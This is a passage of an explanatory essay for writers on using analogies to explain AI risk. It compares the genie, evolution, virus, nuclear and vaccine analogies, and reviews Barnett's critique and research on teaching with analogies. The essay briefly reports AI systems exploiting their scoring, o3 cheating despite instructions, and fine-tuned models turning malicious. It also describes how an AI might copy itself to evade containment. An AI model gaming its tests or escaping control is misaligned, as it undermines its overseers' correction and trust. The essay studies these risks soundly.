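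Comparing a network to a seed can also mislead. A tomato seed contains the instructions for a tomato plant and won't grow into a peach tree in any soil. A network usually starts from random numbers, so what it becomes depends far more on the data and scoring that developers choose. A plant also keeps growing by itself, whereas the numbers in a released model generally stay the same until its developers train it again.

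Developers also write a lot of text that affects what a system does, such as a chatbot's *system prompt*, the instructions in ordinary language that it receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that some of the model's responses to people who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt for its own website, and planned changes in training for later models. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* describes a similar case, in which Opus 4.8 gave some poor responses in mental health conversations, mainly when it ran without a system prompt, and Anthropic reduced them on its website by strengthening the prompt.

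Other choices can be very specific. Anthropic designed Claude Opus 5's safeguards to let the model look for security flaws in source code, the readable text of a program, but to block it from looking for flaws in finished programs in machine form, a technique that attackers use more often. Developers can also affect what a model is good at by deciding what not to teach it. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes that model's relative weakness at risky tasks such as cyberattacks partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training.

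All these examples come from one company, and none of them shows that developers can get any behaviour they like. Somebody also wrote the instructions not to cheat, which failed to stop o3. Developers choose a great deal but can't be sure of the result, and both facts matter when someone asks who is responsible. People are more likely to blame a builder for a fallen wall than a gardener for blight. A company might therefore find the word "grown" convenient, although a writer who uses it to explain the risks probably wants to hold the company to account.

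A literal sentence can include both halves: "Developers choose the data, the scoring and the instructions, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that produce the behaviour, and nobody can reliably predict from those numbers what the system will do."

### The four analogies compared

These analogies explain different points, so a writer rarely has to choose between them. The entries on false inferences and best use are judgements, while those on current systems rest on the tests and company reports described above.

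| Analogy | Point it explains | Most tempting false inference | Current systems | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas or the genie | A system may sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. | The machine takes words literally because it doesn't understand them. | They usually grasp what people intend, but sometimes exploit the scoring anyway. | Explaining why objectives are hard to choose |
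| Human evolution | Training for a result may not produce a system that wants that result. | AI systems have survival instincts, and nobody can steer the process. | Training can strengthen unwanted tendencies that appear in new settings. It is unclear whether these amount to goals. | Showing that such a gap is possible, not predicting how fast AI will improve |
| Child who inherits a company | Good behaviour in a test is compatible with bad motives. | Motives exist before training, and testers have no help. | Testers can still detect much misbehaviour, but each method misses some. Some models state that they are being tested. | Explaining what happens when people can no longer judge the work |
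| "Grown, not built" | Nobody writes the behaviour line by line. | Developers choose little and understand nothing. | Developers choose data, scoring, instructions and safeguards, without full control over the result. | Correcting the belief that AI is ordinary software |

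## When an analogy is taken as evidence

Joe Carlsmith compared AI to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it gets out, one of ten AI risk analogies that Barnett (2024) collected in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*. The comparison clearly explains the worry that an AI system might cause a problem that grows while people are trying to stop it. But someone who hears it may also conclude that AI probably will behave this way, even though they have only heard facts about viruses.

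It is easy to mistake an analogy for evidence. When a reader carries a relation over from viruses to AI, she forms a belief about AI and may forget that it began as an illustration. Knowing that the statement about viruses is true can also make the statement about AI feel true.

### The form of the argument

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an argument by analogy. In a version slightly simplified from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), it runs:

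1. The source has A and B.
2. The target has A.
3. Therefore, the target has B, or something like it.

The premises of an argument from analogy don't guarantee its conclusion, so readers have to judge how strongly the premises support it. In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid used such an argument to suggest that other planets might be inhabited.

| | Earth | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| A | orbits the sun, turns on its axis, has a moon | orbits the sun, turns on its axis, has moons |
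| B | supports life | may support life |

Everything in the first row is true, but it is weak evidence about whether Mars has life. Adding that both planets have mountains and a north pole would not have improved Reid's argument. The argument needs a link within the Earth column (some process by which A brings about B) and a reason to think that the same process operates on Mars. The philosopher Mary Hesse called the similarities across such a table horizontal relations and the links within a column vertical relations, which she required to be causal.

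Counting similarities can even lead to nonsense. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that lines of the same length do too.

Readers will readily carry a causal relation over from the familiar case to the case being explained, as Gentner's systematicity principle predicts. They still have to check that the cause exists in the case being explained.

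A rough calculation shows how much depends on that check. Let *s* be the probability that the process that produces B in the source also operates in the target. Let *q* be the probability of B if it does, and *b* the probability of B if it doesn't. Then

P(B) = *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose the probability of B is 0.9 if the source and target share the process (*q*) and 0.1 if they don't (*b*). If the probability that they share it (*s*) is 0.8, the overall probability of B is 0.74. If *s* is only 0.1, it is 0.18. A more vivid source makes B easier to picture but does not change *s*.

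Hesse's condition is a little too strict, because people have argued well from analogies before they knew the cause. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. Metal points attracted the electricity, so he thought they might attract lightning too, and he ended with "Let the experiment be made." In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a compound with a structure like morphine's made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. In both cases the analogy was a good reason to run a test, and the test provided the evidence. Writers on AI safety often can't run the test because the system they are worried about doesn't exist yet, so it is tempting to stop at the analogy.

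### The engineered virus

In Carlsmith's comparison, A is getting out and B is becoming harder to contain. A virus that gets out becomes harder to contain because it makes copies of itself. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, a single case leads to *Rⁿ* new cases in the *n*th round of infection. With *R* = 2, there are 1,024 new cases in the tenth round, far more than a team able to trace the first few contacts could handle. If people isolate the sick quickly enough to bring *R* below 1, the outbreak shrinks.

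| A virus spreads because | An AI system would spread in the same way only if |
|---|---|
| it makes copies of itself | it could copy its own files to other computers |
| it finds hosts almost everywhere | it could find enough computers able to run it, which for the largest models means specialised chips |
| people pass it on before they know they are ill | nobody noticed the copies or cut off their computing power |
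| *R* is above 1 | each copy made more than one further copy before someone shut it down |

Whether AI meets these conditions depends on the system. If a chatbot that runs only on its developer's computers gives dangerous advice, the developer can switch it off, however many people use it. A model whose files have leaked may be impossible to recall because people share the files, not because the model copies itself. An AI system might also be hard to contain because it could plan to avoid detection, which a virus can't do.

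The virus analogy therefore helps readers ask whether *R* would be above 1 for AI. To answer that, researchers have to find out what AI systems can do and how quickly people can stop them, because facts about viruses don't establish either.

### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

The other analogies on Barnett's list include an octopus, a summoning and the Terminator. He accepts that an analogy can explain a new concept or convey a picture, but he complains that people often mistake analogies for arguments, and often intend them as arguments.

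He thinks this happens partly because people can mistake an analogy for a model. A real model of AI would describe how the systems work in enough detail to predict something about them. An analogy also offers plenty of detail, but the detail comes from whatever AI is being compared to. Someone who pictures a demon stepping through a portal can make many predictions about what happens next, but they all come from stories about demons.

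Barnett also thinks that writers pick analogies to suit their conclusions. In a podcast interview, Cotra repeated a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He agrees the chimpanzee analogy shows that misalignment is possible, since kind treatment doesn't guarantee a safe adult. But it doesn't show that misalignment is likely, and a writer who wanted the opposite conclusion could use the dog. He makes the same complaint about writers who choose human evolution over a person's lifetime of learning as their analogy.

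Finally, Barnett accuses people who worry about AI of examining only their opponents' analogies. They quickly find the flaw when someone compares AI to a toaster or Google Maps. Cotra, for example, points out that people designed Google Maps and wrote the code that determines what it does, whereas nobody produces a modern AI system that way. Barnett agrees with her, but wants people to be just as strict about the chimpanzee analogy.

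The complaint about selection is the most serious of the three, because it applies even when every analogy is accurate. A writer who wants to know how often animals turn on the people who raised them has to count dogs, horses and parrots as well as chimpanzees. Barnett calls for this kind of search whenever someone uses an analogy to establish a base rate, meaning how often something happens across all the relevant cases. Even a good count of animals wouldn't show whether AI systems turn dangerous, or stay safe, for the same reasons animals do.

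### Replies to Barnett

Many commenters on the article thought it asked for too much. Several argued that nobody can think about something new without comparing it to something else. David Manheim, who also writes about AI risk, pointed out that the future systems Barnett was describing don't exist yet either. Barnett had called his own expectations a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, and Manheim replied that this hid the reasoning, whereas an analogy at least makes the argument explicit.

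Another commenter pointed out that Barnett had used an analogy himself. His sketch of the future has AI systems "born directly into our society" to fill "human-shaped holes", which makes them sound like children, and therefore safe. Barnett answered that he had meant the passage as a picture, not an argument, and added a note to say so. The exchange makes his warning more convincing, because if a critic of analogies can suggest one without saying so, readers must often meet analogies that nobody has pointed out to them. Even if all thinking involves comparison, it doesn't follow that every comparison is evidence.

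Chris Leong objected that most people need something concrete, so giving up analogies would be a losing strategy. This is a good reason to explain ideas with analogies, which Barnett allows, but not to believe the analogies' conclusions. Finding out what persuades the public would require surveys.

One commenter proposed, as a compromise, treating analogies as weak evidence that any model or base rate overrides. He saw no sharp line between an analogy and a base rate. The harder it is for an opponent to respond with a different set of cases, the more a comparison should count as a base rate. Few people will object when an insurer estimates a 60-year-old's chance of dying this year from the deaths of other 60-year-olds. But if a writer treats AI as one more new technology, opponents will reply that it is more like a new species or a new weapon, and each of these comparisons gives a different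 estimate.

Another commenter attributed the one-sided scrutiny to lack of time. People put more effort into criticising a bad argument when they also think its conclusion is wrong, the commenter said, so their silence about the chimpanzee analogy doesn't imply approval. That may well be true, but a newcomer reading the discussion can't tell which arguments people agreed with and which they didn't bother to criticise.

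### Aliens and domesticated animals

Leong suggested that writers pair their analogy with an opposing one and explain where between the two they think AI lies. Aliens and domesticated animals make a good pair. Russell has described building superior AI as "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. Barnett says that, on a forum where many people worry about AI, he meets much more resistance for comparing AI to domesticated animals than he would expect for comparing it to aliens.

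| | Aliens | Domesticated animals |
|---|---|---|
| What a reader may conclude | AI systems will have strange and perhaps hostile aims. | AI systems will be tame and useful. |
| Why this might be true of the source | Aliens would share no history with us. | For many generations, people bred the animals that suited them. |
| What AI has in common with it | An AI system may not think as a person does, even when it talks like one. | Developers use training to favour the behaviour they want. |
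| Where AI differs | AI systems learn from human writing, and people choose how to train them. | No farm animal was ever more capable than the people who bred it. |

The first premise of the argument from aliens is hard to support, because nobody has met an alien. One commenter saw this as an advantage. He argued that people know they know nothing about aliens, so the comparison won't make them overconfident, while a comparison with today's AI systems might. Barnett replied that the word "alien" brings quite specific images to mind, including Hollywood aliens bent on extermination.

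The known facts about domesticated animals are less reassuring than they first seem. Another commenter observed that humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and that each took a long time.

A reader who sees both the alien and the dog analogy can notice that they imply different things about what selection achieves. The reader can then ask whether repeatedly selecting for good behaviour will produce a system with good aims, even when the system is more capable than the people selecting. Neither analogy can answer that question, but a reader who had seen only one might not have thought to ask it.

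### Is AI like a pathogen?

Manheim defended analogies against Barnett, but he argues against one in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. He compares AI with natural and engineered pathogens and finds the differences more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, whereas AI could also do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, markets and governments. Biology also has decades of work on laboratory accidents, an international ban on biological weapons and mandatory disease reporting. When Manheim wrote, AI had almost none of this. He estimated that at most a few thousand people were working on managing its risks, on perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Developers had no official body to report incidents to.

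Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody can add up the similarities, subtract the differences and get an overall score. He asked whether he and Manheim are more alike than different. They are nearly identical in anatomy but probably not in their taste in films, so the question has no answer unless someone says what the comparison is for.

Manheim's own list of differences between AI and disease supports Byrnes, because most of them suggest that AI is harder to defend against. These differences weaken the claim that measures borrowed from biology will work for AI, but they strengthen the claim that AI deserves at least as much concern as disease, which is what one commenter concluded.

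By the end, their positions were close. Manheim was willing to say that AI is like biological weapons *in that* countries may pursue both because they seem powerful, without appreciating the danger if they escape control. He objected to the general claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. Byrnes thought "Biorisk is Often an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk" would be a better title. Manheim still insisted that in practice people don't separate the similarities from the differences, even if an ideal reasoner would. Byrnes is right about the logic, since the same difference can ruin one argument and help another. But Manheim's worry is also reasonable, because a writer can't count on other people to repeat the words after "in that".

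### Analogies in law and policy

Policymakers may act on an analogy without examining it as an argument. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, written by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, surveys 55 analogies for AI and lists what each one leads policymakers to notice. If they think of AI as a product, they turn to product safety law. If they think of it as a weapon, they worry about its spread to other countries and to terrorists. If they think of it as "the new electricity", they focus on economic growth and who benefits. Maas doesn't rank the analogies because he thinks each may suit some purposes and not others.

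Each of these metaphors also leaves something out. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of his argument, says, for example, that regulators who think of AI as a product may overlook risks that arise during development, or violations of people's rights that don't look like harm to a consumer.

It is less clear how strongly an analogy affects people's choice of policy. Maas cites a 2011 study of crime, not AI, in which some participants read a description of crime as a "beast" and others read a description of it as a "virus". The virus group put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. Most participants in both groups still preferred law-and-order policies, but the majority was smaller in the virus group.

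Analogies have a more official role in court, because judges try to treat similar cases alike. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. Maas explains that if a court compares a chatbot to a search engine, the chatbot's developer may get some of that protection. If the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content, the developer could be liable for that content.

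Judges also need to identify the similarity that matters. In 1932, Britain's House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a customer who became ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that a court later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse, but another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane. A crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the workman had been able to examine the crane, while the customer had no chance to examine the ginger beer. The link between having no chance to examine a product and the manufacturer's liability is a legal reason, not a physical cause, but the argument depends on it in the same way.

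### Nuclear weapons and AI inspectors

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In its simplest form, the argument for one is that AI, like nuclear technology, is dangerous and countries compete over it. Since the IAEA helps to control nuclear technology, the argument goes, a similar agency would help to control AI.

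Nuclear inspection is possible because of the materials involved, not because of danger or competition. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce and which instruments can measure. Several of the works Hatz reviewed object that AI software has no such ingredient, since it is intangible, spreads widely and changes fast. Some researchers therefore compare uranium with advanced computer chips instead.

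| What helps nuclear inspectors | AI software | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| There is a physical material to count. | No | Yes |
| Few places can produce it. | No | Yes |
| It gives off radiation. | No | No |
| Nobody can build a weapon without it. | No equivalent | Partly. Training a leading model takes many chips, but people can copy the finished model. |

The argument from chips is better than the one from danger and competition because it depends on a process that the two cases partly share, in which whoever controls a scarce input can limit what others make from it. As the last row shows, the argument is weakest if someone releases or steals a trained model, because controls on chips may then come too late.

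Hatz thinks critics who list such differences overlook other uses of the nuclear analogy. Researchers can draw on it for concepts to describe rivalry between states and for lessons from failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead would look just as unfair to that country's rivals.

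This lesson applies to AI only if governments distrust a rival's advantage today for the same reasons as in the 1940s. That shared cause is easier to believe in than a likeness between software and plutonium, which the lesson doesn't require. But the lesson comes from a single case, and Hatz notes that researchers who draw on this history acknowledge the problem.

The more recent *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the nuclear analogy both to explain and to argue. It openly takes nuclear arms control as its main comparison, puts clarity ahead of precision, and passes over alternatives such as chemical weapons treaties to keep the argument coherent. That is a sensible choice for an explanation. But it also justifies the comparison by saying that the risks from military AI are comparable to those from nuclear weapons, and the comparison is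 also meant to help readers grasp the stakes and the urgency. A reader who feels that urgency because she is picturing a nuclear war still needs a reason, based on facts about military AI, to think that it is as dangerous.

### Delete the analogy

A writer can check whether an analogy has taken the place of evidence by deleting it and reading what is left. Here is a passage made up for the purpose:

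> An AI system that got out would be like an engineered virus. It would become harder and harder to contain. Governments should therefore ban any system that might get out.

Without the virus, the second sentence is a bare assertion, and the demand for a ban depends on it. The writer now has to look for reasons that concern AI:

> If an AI system could copy itself to other computers faster than people could find and shut down the copies, it would become harder and harder to contain. Governments should therefore require developers to test for this ability before they release a system.

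In this version, the writer states the condition her argument depends on and asks for a test of part of that condition. She can put the virus back as an illustration, because a reader who rejects the comparison will still have the argument. She should also check for single words that imply an analogy. If she writes that an AI system "breeds" or that it "infects" other computers, she is still comparing it to a virus, even without using the word.

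Sometimes she will find nothing to put in the gap. She can then keep the analogy to explain her worry, but she should change "would" to "might" and take out the ban.

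## How to state where an analogy breaks

AI researchers sometimes say that they can vaccinate a language model against a bad trait. A newcomer knows that people get vaccines before they are exposed to the germ, that the dose is weak or harmless, that the body learns to fight the germ, and that the protection lasts. She can't tell which of these facts also hold for the model, because that depends on how the technique works, which is what she hoped to learn from the analogy.

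Writers already understand the subject they are explaining, so they ignore an analogy's false inferences without noticing and may not realise that readers need a warning. On his website Science-Education-Research, Keith Taber advises teachers to state the differences between an analogy and its subject even when they seem too obvious to mention.

### Two procedures for teachers

Science educators have built this advice into routines for teaching with analogies. Shawn Glynn based the Teaching-With-Analogies model on how good teachers and textbook authors work. It has six steps, shown here for a lesson that compares a cell to a factory:

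1. Introduce the target. The lesson is about the parts of a cell and what they do.
2. Remind pupils of the source. They say what they know about factories.
3. Identify the relevant features of both, such as a supply of power and something that controls the work.
4. Map the similarities. Mitochondria correspond to the power plant, the nucleus to the control centre and the membrane to the outer wall.
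5. Say where the analogy breaks down. For example, a cell can divide into two complete cells, and a factory can't.
6. Draw conclusions about the cell.

A teaching guide from California State University, Northridge recommends the same steps to get the benefits of analogies while reducing the dangers. Pupils hear about the limits after the mapping but before they draw conclusions from it.

David Treagust, Allan Harrison and Grady Venville published the Focus-Action-Reflection (FAR) guide in 1998. It gives more attention to what the teacher does before and after the lesson:

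- Focus: before the lesson, the teacher asks whether the concept is difficult or abstract enough to need an analogy, what pupils already know about it, and whether they know the source.
- Action: during the lesson, the class discusses the "likes", the ways in which source and target correspond, and then the "unlikes".
- Reflection: afterwards, the teacher considers whether the analogy helped or confused pupils, and what to change next time.

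A writer can complete the first two stages at her desk, but the third is harder because, unlike a teacher, she doesn't see her readers' faces or mark their homework.

Glynn's steps have some experimental support. In *Elaborate Analogies in Science Text*, May tested them on 198 eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) near Birmingham, Alabama. Every pupil read about 1,000 words on the animal cell, with a labelled drawing. One group read only that, a second also read a sentence comparing the cell to a factory, and a third also got an elaborate analogy that followed all six steps, with seven correspondences, a drawing of a cell-like factory and a statement of where the analogy breaks down. May also told half of the pupils in each group to think about what a cell might be like.

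The table gives the average number of cell parts, out of seven, whose function pupils could explain.

| Text | Before reading | Straight after | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analogy | 1.0 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| One sentence | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Elaborate analogy | 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

Pupils who had both the elaborate analogy and the hint to think of one scored best straight after reading. May reports that this advantage didn't carry over to the test three weeks later, though the dissertation's discussion says in one place that the effect lasted. The result is also weaker than it looks, because the pupils with no analogy ended 0.8 points behind the elaborate group but had started about half a point behind.

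The study also doesn't show what the fifth step contributed, because the elaborate text added all six steps and a picture at once. In the test, pupils had to draw a cell, name its parts and say what each part does. A pupil could have got full marks while believing something about cells that is true only of factories. Classroom studies of the FAR guide tend to have the same problem. They assess a whole planned lesson, so a good result wouldn't show that the unlikes helped.

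### What medical students took from single analogies

In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) doubt that a warning about an analogy's limits is enough. They asked medical students open-ended questions about the heart, blood and muscles, and traced common errors to eight ways an analogy can mislead.

| How the analogy misleads | Source | What students got wrong |
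|---|---|---|
| A known difference has consequences that students miss | Household pipes, which are rigid | They treated everything that opposes blood flow as if it were resistance in a pipe. |
| The source lacks something important | Taps, where the pressure is constant | They left out the effect of the heart speeding up the blood at every beat. |
| The source has something extra | A single muscle fibre, which loses force if it stretches too far | They thought the whole heart does the same. |
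| A feature that few people notice is different | Skeletal muscle, which always works at full activation | They overlooked activation in heart muscle, where it varies. |
| The source matches the appearance but not the cause | A saggy, overstretched balloon | They thought that stretching makes a heart fail, when a failing heart enlarges. |
| The scale is wrong | Connected soap bubbles, as a contrast with air sacs in the lungs | They missed what happens inside the bubble's wall, which explains the contrast. |
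| A technical term has an everyday meaning | "Compliance", meaning stretchiness | They imagined vessels surrendering to the blood or obeying orders. |
| An ordinary word has the wrong associations | Blood "pooling" in the veins | They thought of it as standing outside the circulation. |

The first row is the most useful one for a writer. The students already knew that blood vessels stretch, so it wouldn't have helped if their teacher had said "unlike pipes, blood vessels stretch". Their mistake was to assume that stretchiness could matter only by making a vessel wider or narrower. They assumed this because resistance is the only thing that substantially opposes the flow in a rigid pipe under steady pressure. A better warning would be "Stretchiness affects the flow in its own right, not just by changing the vessel's width."

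According to Spiro and colleagues, such errors occur even when teachers and textbooks stress that the analogy is inadequate. Over time, students remember the analogy and forget the caveat. But the examples come from studies designed for other purposes, and the report doesn't give the wording of the caveats or compare students who heard one with students who didn't. The evidence therefore shows that warnings can fail, but not that they make no difference, or that a warning that names the mistake would fail as often as one that only says the analogy is imperfect.

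Their remedy is to correct one analogy with another. A muscle fibre shortens because tiny arms reach out from one filament, grip its neighbour and pull it along. Students often learn this through a rowing crew, whose oars correspond to the arms. The crew leaves students with the idea that all the arms pull at once and may get tangled, so Spiro and colleagues add more sources:

- Two crews facing each other in the same boat show that the arms pull towards the middle.
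- A turnbuckle, a threaded fitting that draws two rods together, shows that the arms pull on something attached to them (oars slip through water) and that the fibre can shorten only so far.
- Finger cuffs, a woven tube that narrows when someone pulls on it, show that the fibre gets thinner as it stretches, and that stretching has a limit too.
- A galley on which someone calls out the numbers of the rowers who should pull shows that the arms take turns.

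The student imagines all of these as layers of one picture and focuses on whichever layer suits the question. Even then, none of them explains where the arms get their energy.

This asks a lot of readers. Many have never seen a turnbuckle, and those who have would still need to remember which picture to trust on which point. Spiro and colleagues think students can manage because there are only a few pictures, introduced one at a time, but they hadn't completed any formal tests. Some of their informal evidence comes from asking readers to consider how the drawings have just affected them. That relies on readers' judgement of their own understanding and has the same weaknesses as other such judgements.

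They recommend the method for students who are past the introduction and need to understand a complex concept accurately. They accept that simpler teaching suits simpler material, and Shute (1996) likewise suggests that their warnings may apply less to simple concepts. A doctor needs to understand heart muscle exactly, but someone reading a newspaper article about AI usually doesn't need five analogies for one idea.

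A simpler remedy is to replace the misleading analogy with another. For students who picture a failing heart as an overstretched balloon, Spiro and colleagues propose a dying car battery instead, because the main fault lies in how the muscle is energised. The student still has only one analogy to remember.

### The vaccine analogy

The comparison of AI training with vaccination is associated with Anthropic's 2025 work on *persona vectors* and gave a related method, *inoculation prompting*, its name. Both methods deal with a problem in *fine-tuning*, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The model may learn more than they wanted to teach. For instance, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express anti-human views in conversations unrelated to code.

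A persona vector is a list of numbers that represents a trait, such as malice, inside a model. To find it, researchers record the model's internal activity while it produces malicious responses and while it produces ordinary ones, average each set, and subtract the ordinary average from the malicious one. Adding the vector to the model's activity makes the model behave more maliciously, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes adding the vector during fine-tuning so that the model can match malicious examples without itself shifting toward malice. Most of the malice should then disappear when researchers stop adding the vector.

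A small calculation shows why this might work. Let *w* be the amount of malice in the model's own settings and *s* the amount that researchers add from outside, so that the model behaves with malice *w* + *s*. Suppose the examples show malice of 10. Training adjusts *w* to reduce the error

(*w* + *s* − 10)²

With nothing added, *w* rises from 0 to 10. If the researchers add 8, *w* only has to rise to 2, because 2 + 8 matches the examples. After training, they remove the 8, which leaves the model with 2 instead of 10. A real network has billions of settings and can match its examples in many ways, but the reason for the smaller change is the same.

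Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to training examples to limit what a model learns from them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When they then tested the model without the instruction, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. They think the instruction makes the Spanish easier for the model to predict, so training changes its general behaviour less.

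They then tried the method on more worrying traits. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad malice that models picked up from three different sets of examples, including one of insecure code. The wording has to describe the trait. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked nearly as well as an instruction that mentioned Spanish. All of these experiments used fine-tuning on example answers, so they don't show how well the method works in other kinds of training.

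How much of this is like a vaccine?

| True of a vaccine | What happens in the model |
|---|---|
| People have it before they meet the germ. | Researchers add the trait while the model is learning from the flawed examples. |
| The dose is weak or harmless. | The addition has to account for much of the flaw, and the instruction can be as blunt as "malicious, evil". |
| The body learns to fight the germ. | The model doesn't learn to fight the trait. Training just has less reason to build it in. |
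| The protection lasts. | An instruction can still bring the trait out, and later training without the addition could build it in. |

The third row is the serious one. For the model to resist malice, *w* would have to fall below zero, but in the calculation it rises to 2. If a user then adds 8 by telling the model to be malicious, the total is back at 10. Similarly, Tan and colleagues could bring out inoculated traits fairly easily with instructions. The method kept the malice from spreading, but their inoculated models still wrote insecure code.

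Here is a passage, made up for the purpose, that uses the analogy without stating a limit:

> Researchers can protect a language model from a bad trait with a kind of vaccine. While the model trains on flawed examples, they give it a dose of the trait, such as an instruction to be malicious. When they remove the instruction after training, the model is much less malicious than it would have been without the dose.

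Everything in it is accurate, but a reader will probably conclude that the model can now resist people who try to make it malicious. A writer who feels uneasy about this might add a vague warning:

> Like all analogies, this one is imperfect, because a model is not a living body.

The reader knew that already, just as the medical students knew that blood vessels stretch. She still has no reason to give up her false inference. The writer could instead name the inference and say what is true:

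> A vaccinated body has learned to fight the germ, but this model has not learned to resist malice. The instruction made the flawed examples unsurprising, so training on them put little pressure on the model to become malicious. The model may still obey a user who later tells it to be malicious.

This version repairs the error, but it doubles the length of the passage, from 50 words to 100. It also contradicts the main thing most people know about vaccines, which is that they teach the body to defend itself. A literal explanation takes 57 words:

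Researchers can tell a model to be malicious while they train it on flawed examples. The instruction already accounts for the malice in the examples, so training does little to make the model malicious in general. The model shows little malice once they remove the instruction, though a user who gives a similar instruction may bring it back.

If the writer wants an analogy as well, a hoist would be better. Someone who lifts heavy boxes all day gets stronger arms. If a hoist takes most of the weight, his arms change less, and when the hoist is gone he is about as strong as before. The boxes correspond to the flawed examples, the strength to the bad trait, and the hoist to the vector or instruction. The inferences readers are likely to draw from this analogy are mostly true. If he lifts boxes without the hoist, he will get stronger, and if somebody switches the hoist back on, the boxes will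 go up again. The writer does have to mention that nobody wants the strength, which is odd at first. And because the name "inoculation prompting" will make readers think of vaccines anyway, she should tell them once that the model doesn't build up a defence.

### Which limits to state, and where

A writer should state an analogy's limits where they change an answer the reader will need. To find these limits, she can list the questions readers should be able to answer afterwards, then answer each one twice, first using only the analogy's source and then using what she knows about the target. Wherever the two answers differ, the analogy has a limit she should state.

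Gray and Holyoak mention two shortcomings of comparing a cell to a kitchen. Kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, and the analogy leaves out the processes that control which genes a cell uses. A teacher can ignore the first in a lesson on how cells make proteins, because no answer depends on it. The second matters if the pupils will have to explain why a muscle cell and a nerve cell make different proteins. With the vaccine analogy, a newcomer needs to know whether the model will resist a malicious user, but the timing of the dose matters more to an engineer who wants to use the method.

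The limit belongs right after the correspondence that suggests the false inference and before any conclusion that depends on it, as in Glynn's order. A footnote or closing paragraph comes too late for readers who have already drawn the inference, and people who share the passage online will probably leave it out. A limit that matters only for a later point can wait until that point.

The writer can also present a limit as a question. Taber suggests asking pupils how the energy levels of an atom are *not* like the rungs of a ladder, which is less condescending than telling them and shows the teacher how they have understood the comparison. A writer can't hear readers' answers, so she should give the correct one a sentence or two later. Taber also advises teachers to drop an analogy as soon as pupils are comfortable with the new idea. In an article, that means going back to words such as "instruction"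 and "training" once the vaccine analogy has explained the idea, because each further mention of doses and immunity suggests the false inference again.

Sometimes the writer should drop the analogy altogether. It may fail on the very relation the writer wants to explain, as the vaccine analogy does, or it may need so many stated limits that a literal explanation would be shorter. Nobody has established how many limits readers can keep in mind, but a short passage that needs more than two or three probably uses the wrong source for its analogy.

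### Do caveats weaken a text?

Many writers leave limits out because they think caveats make a text dull, timid or hard to follow. There is little evidence on whether caveats do this. May's pupils rated the elaborate text, which included the limits, about as interesting and as easy to understand as the other two, and the differences were not significant. But the elaborate text also had an extra picture, which may have offset any harm from the limits.

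Writers have more reason to worry about stating a limit when they want to persuade. In one survey, counterarguments reversed an argument's effect on readers. But a limit isn't a counterargument. "The model may obey a user who tells it to be malicious" describes what inoculation prompting does, without casting doubt on whether it reduces malice. If adding that sentence makes the passage less impressive, some of the passage's appeal came from a protection the method doesn't provide.

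A caveat could also suggest a mistake that the reader wouldn't have made. Few people would wonder whether a vaccinated model gets a sore arm, so denying it would only distract them. If a writer isn't sure that readers will draw a false inference, she can state the truth without mentioning the error: "Users can still bring out the trait by asking for it."

Spiro and colleagues observed that students forget caveats. This is harder to answer because it suggests that a caveat does too little, not too much. A writer can reduce the problem by choosing a source that needs fewer caveats, such as the hoist. She can also make readers use the limit. After the passage about the vaccine, for example, she might ask what the model will do if a user tells it to be malicious. To answer correctly, readers have to set the vaccine analogy aside and think about what training changed.

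## How to test an analogy on readers

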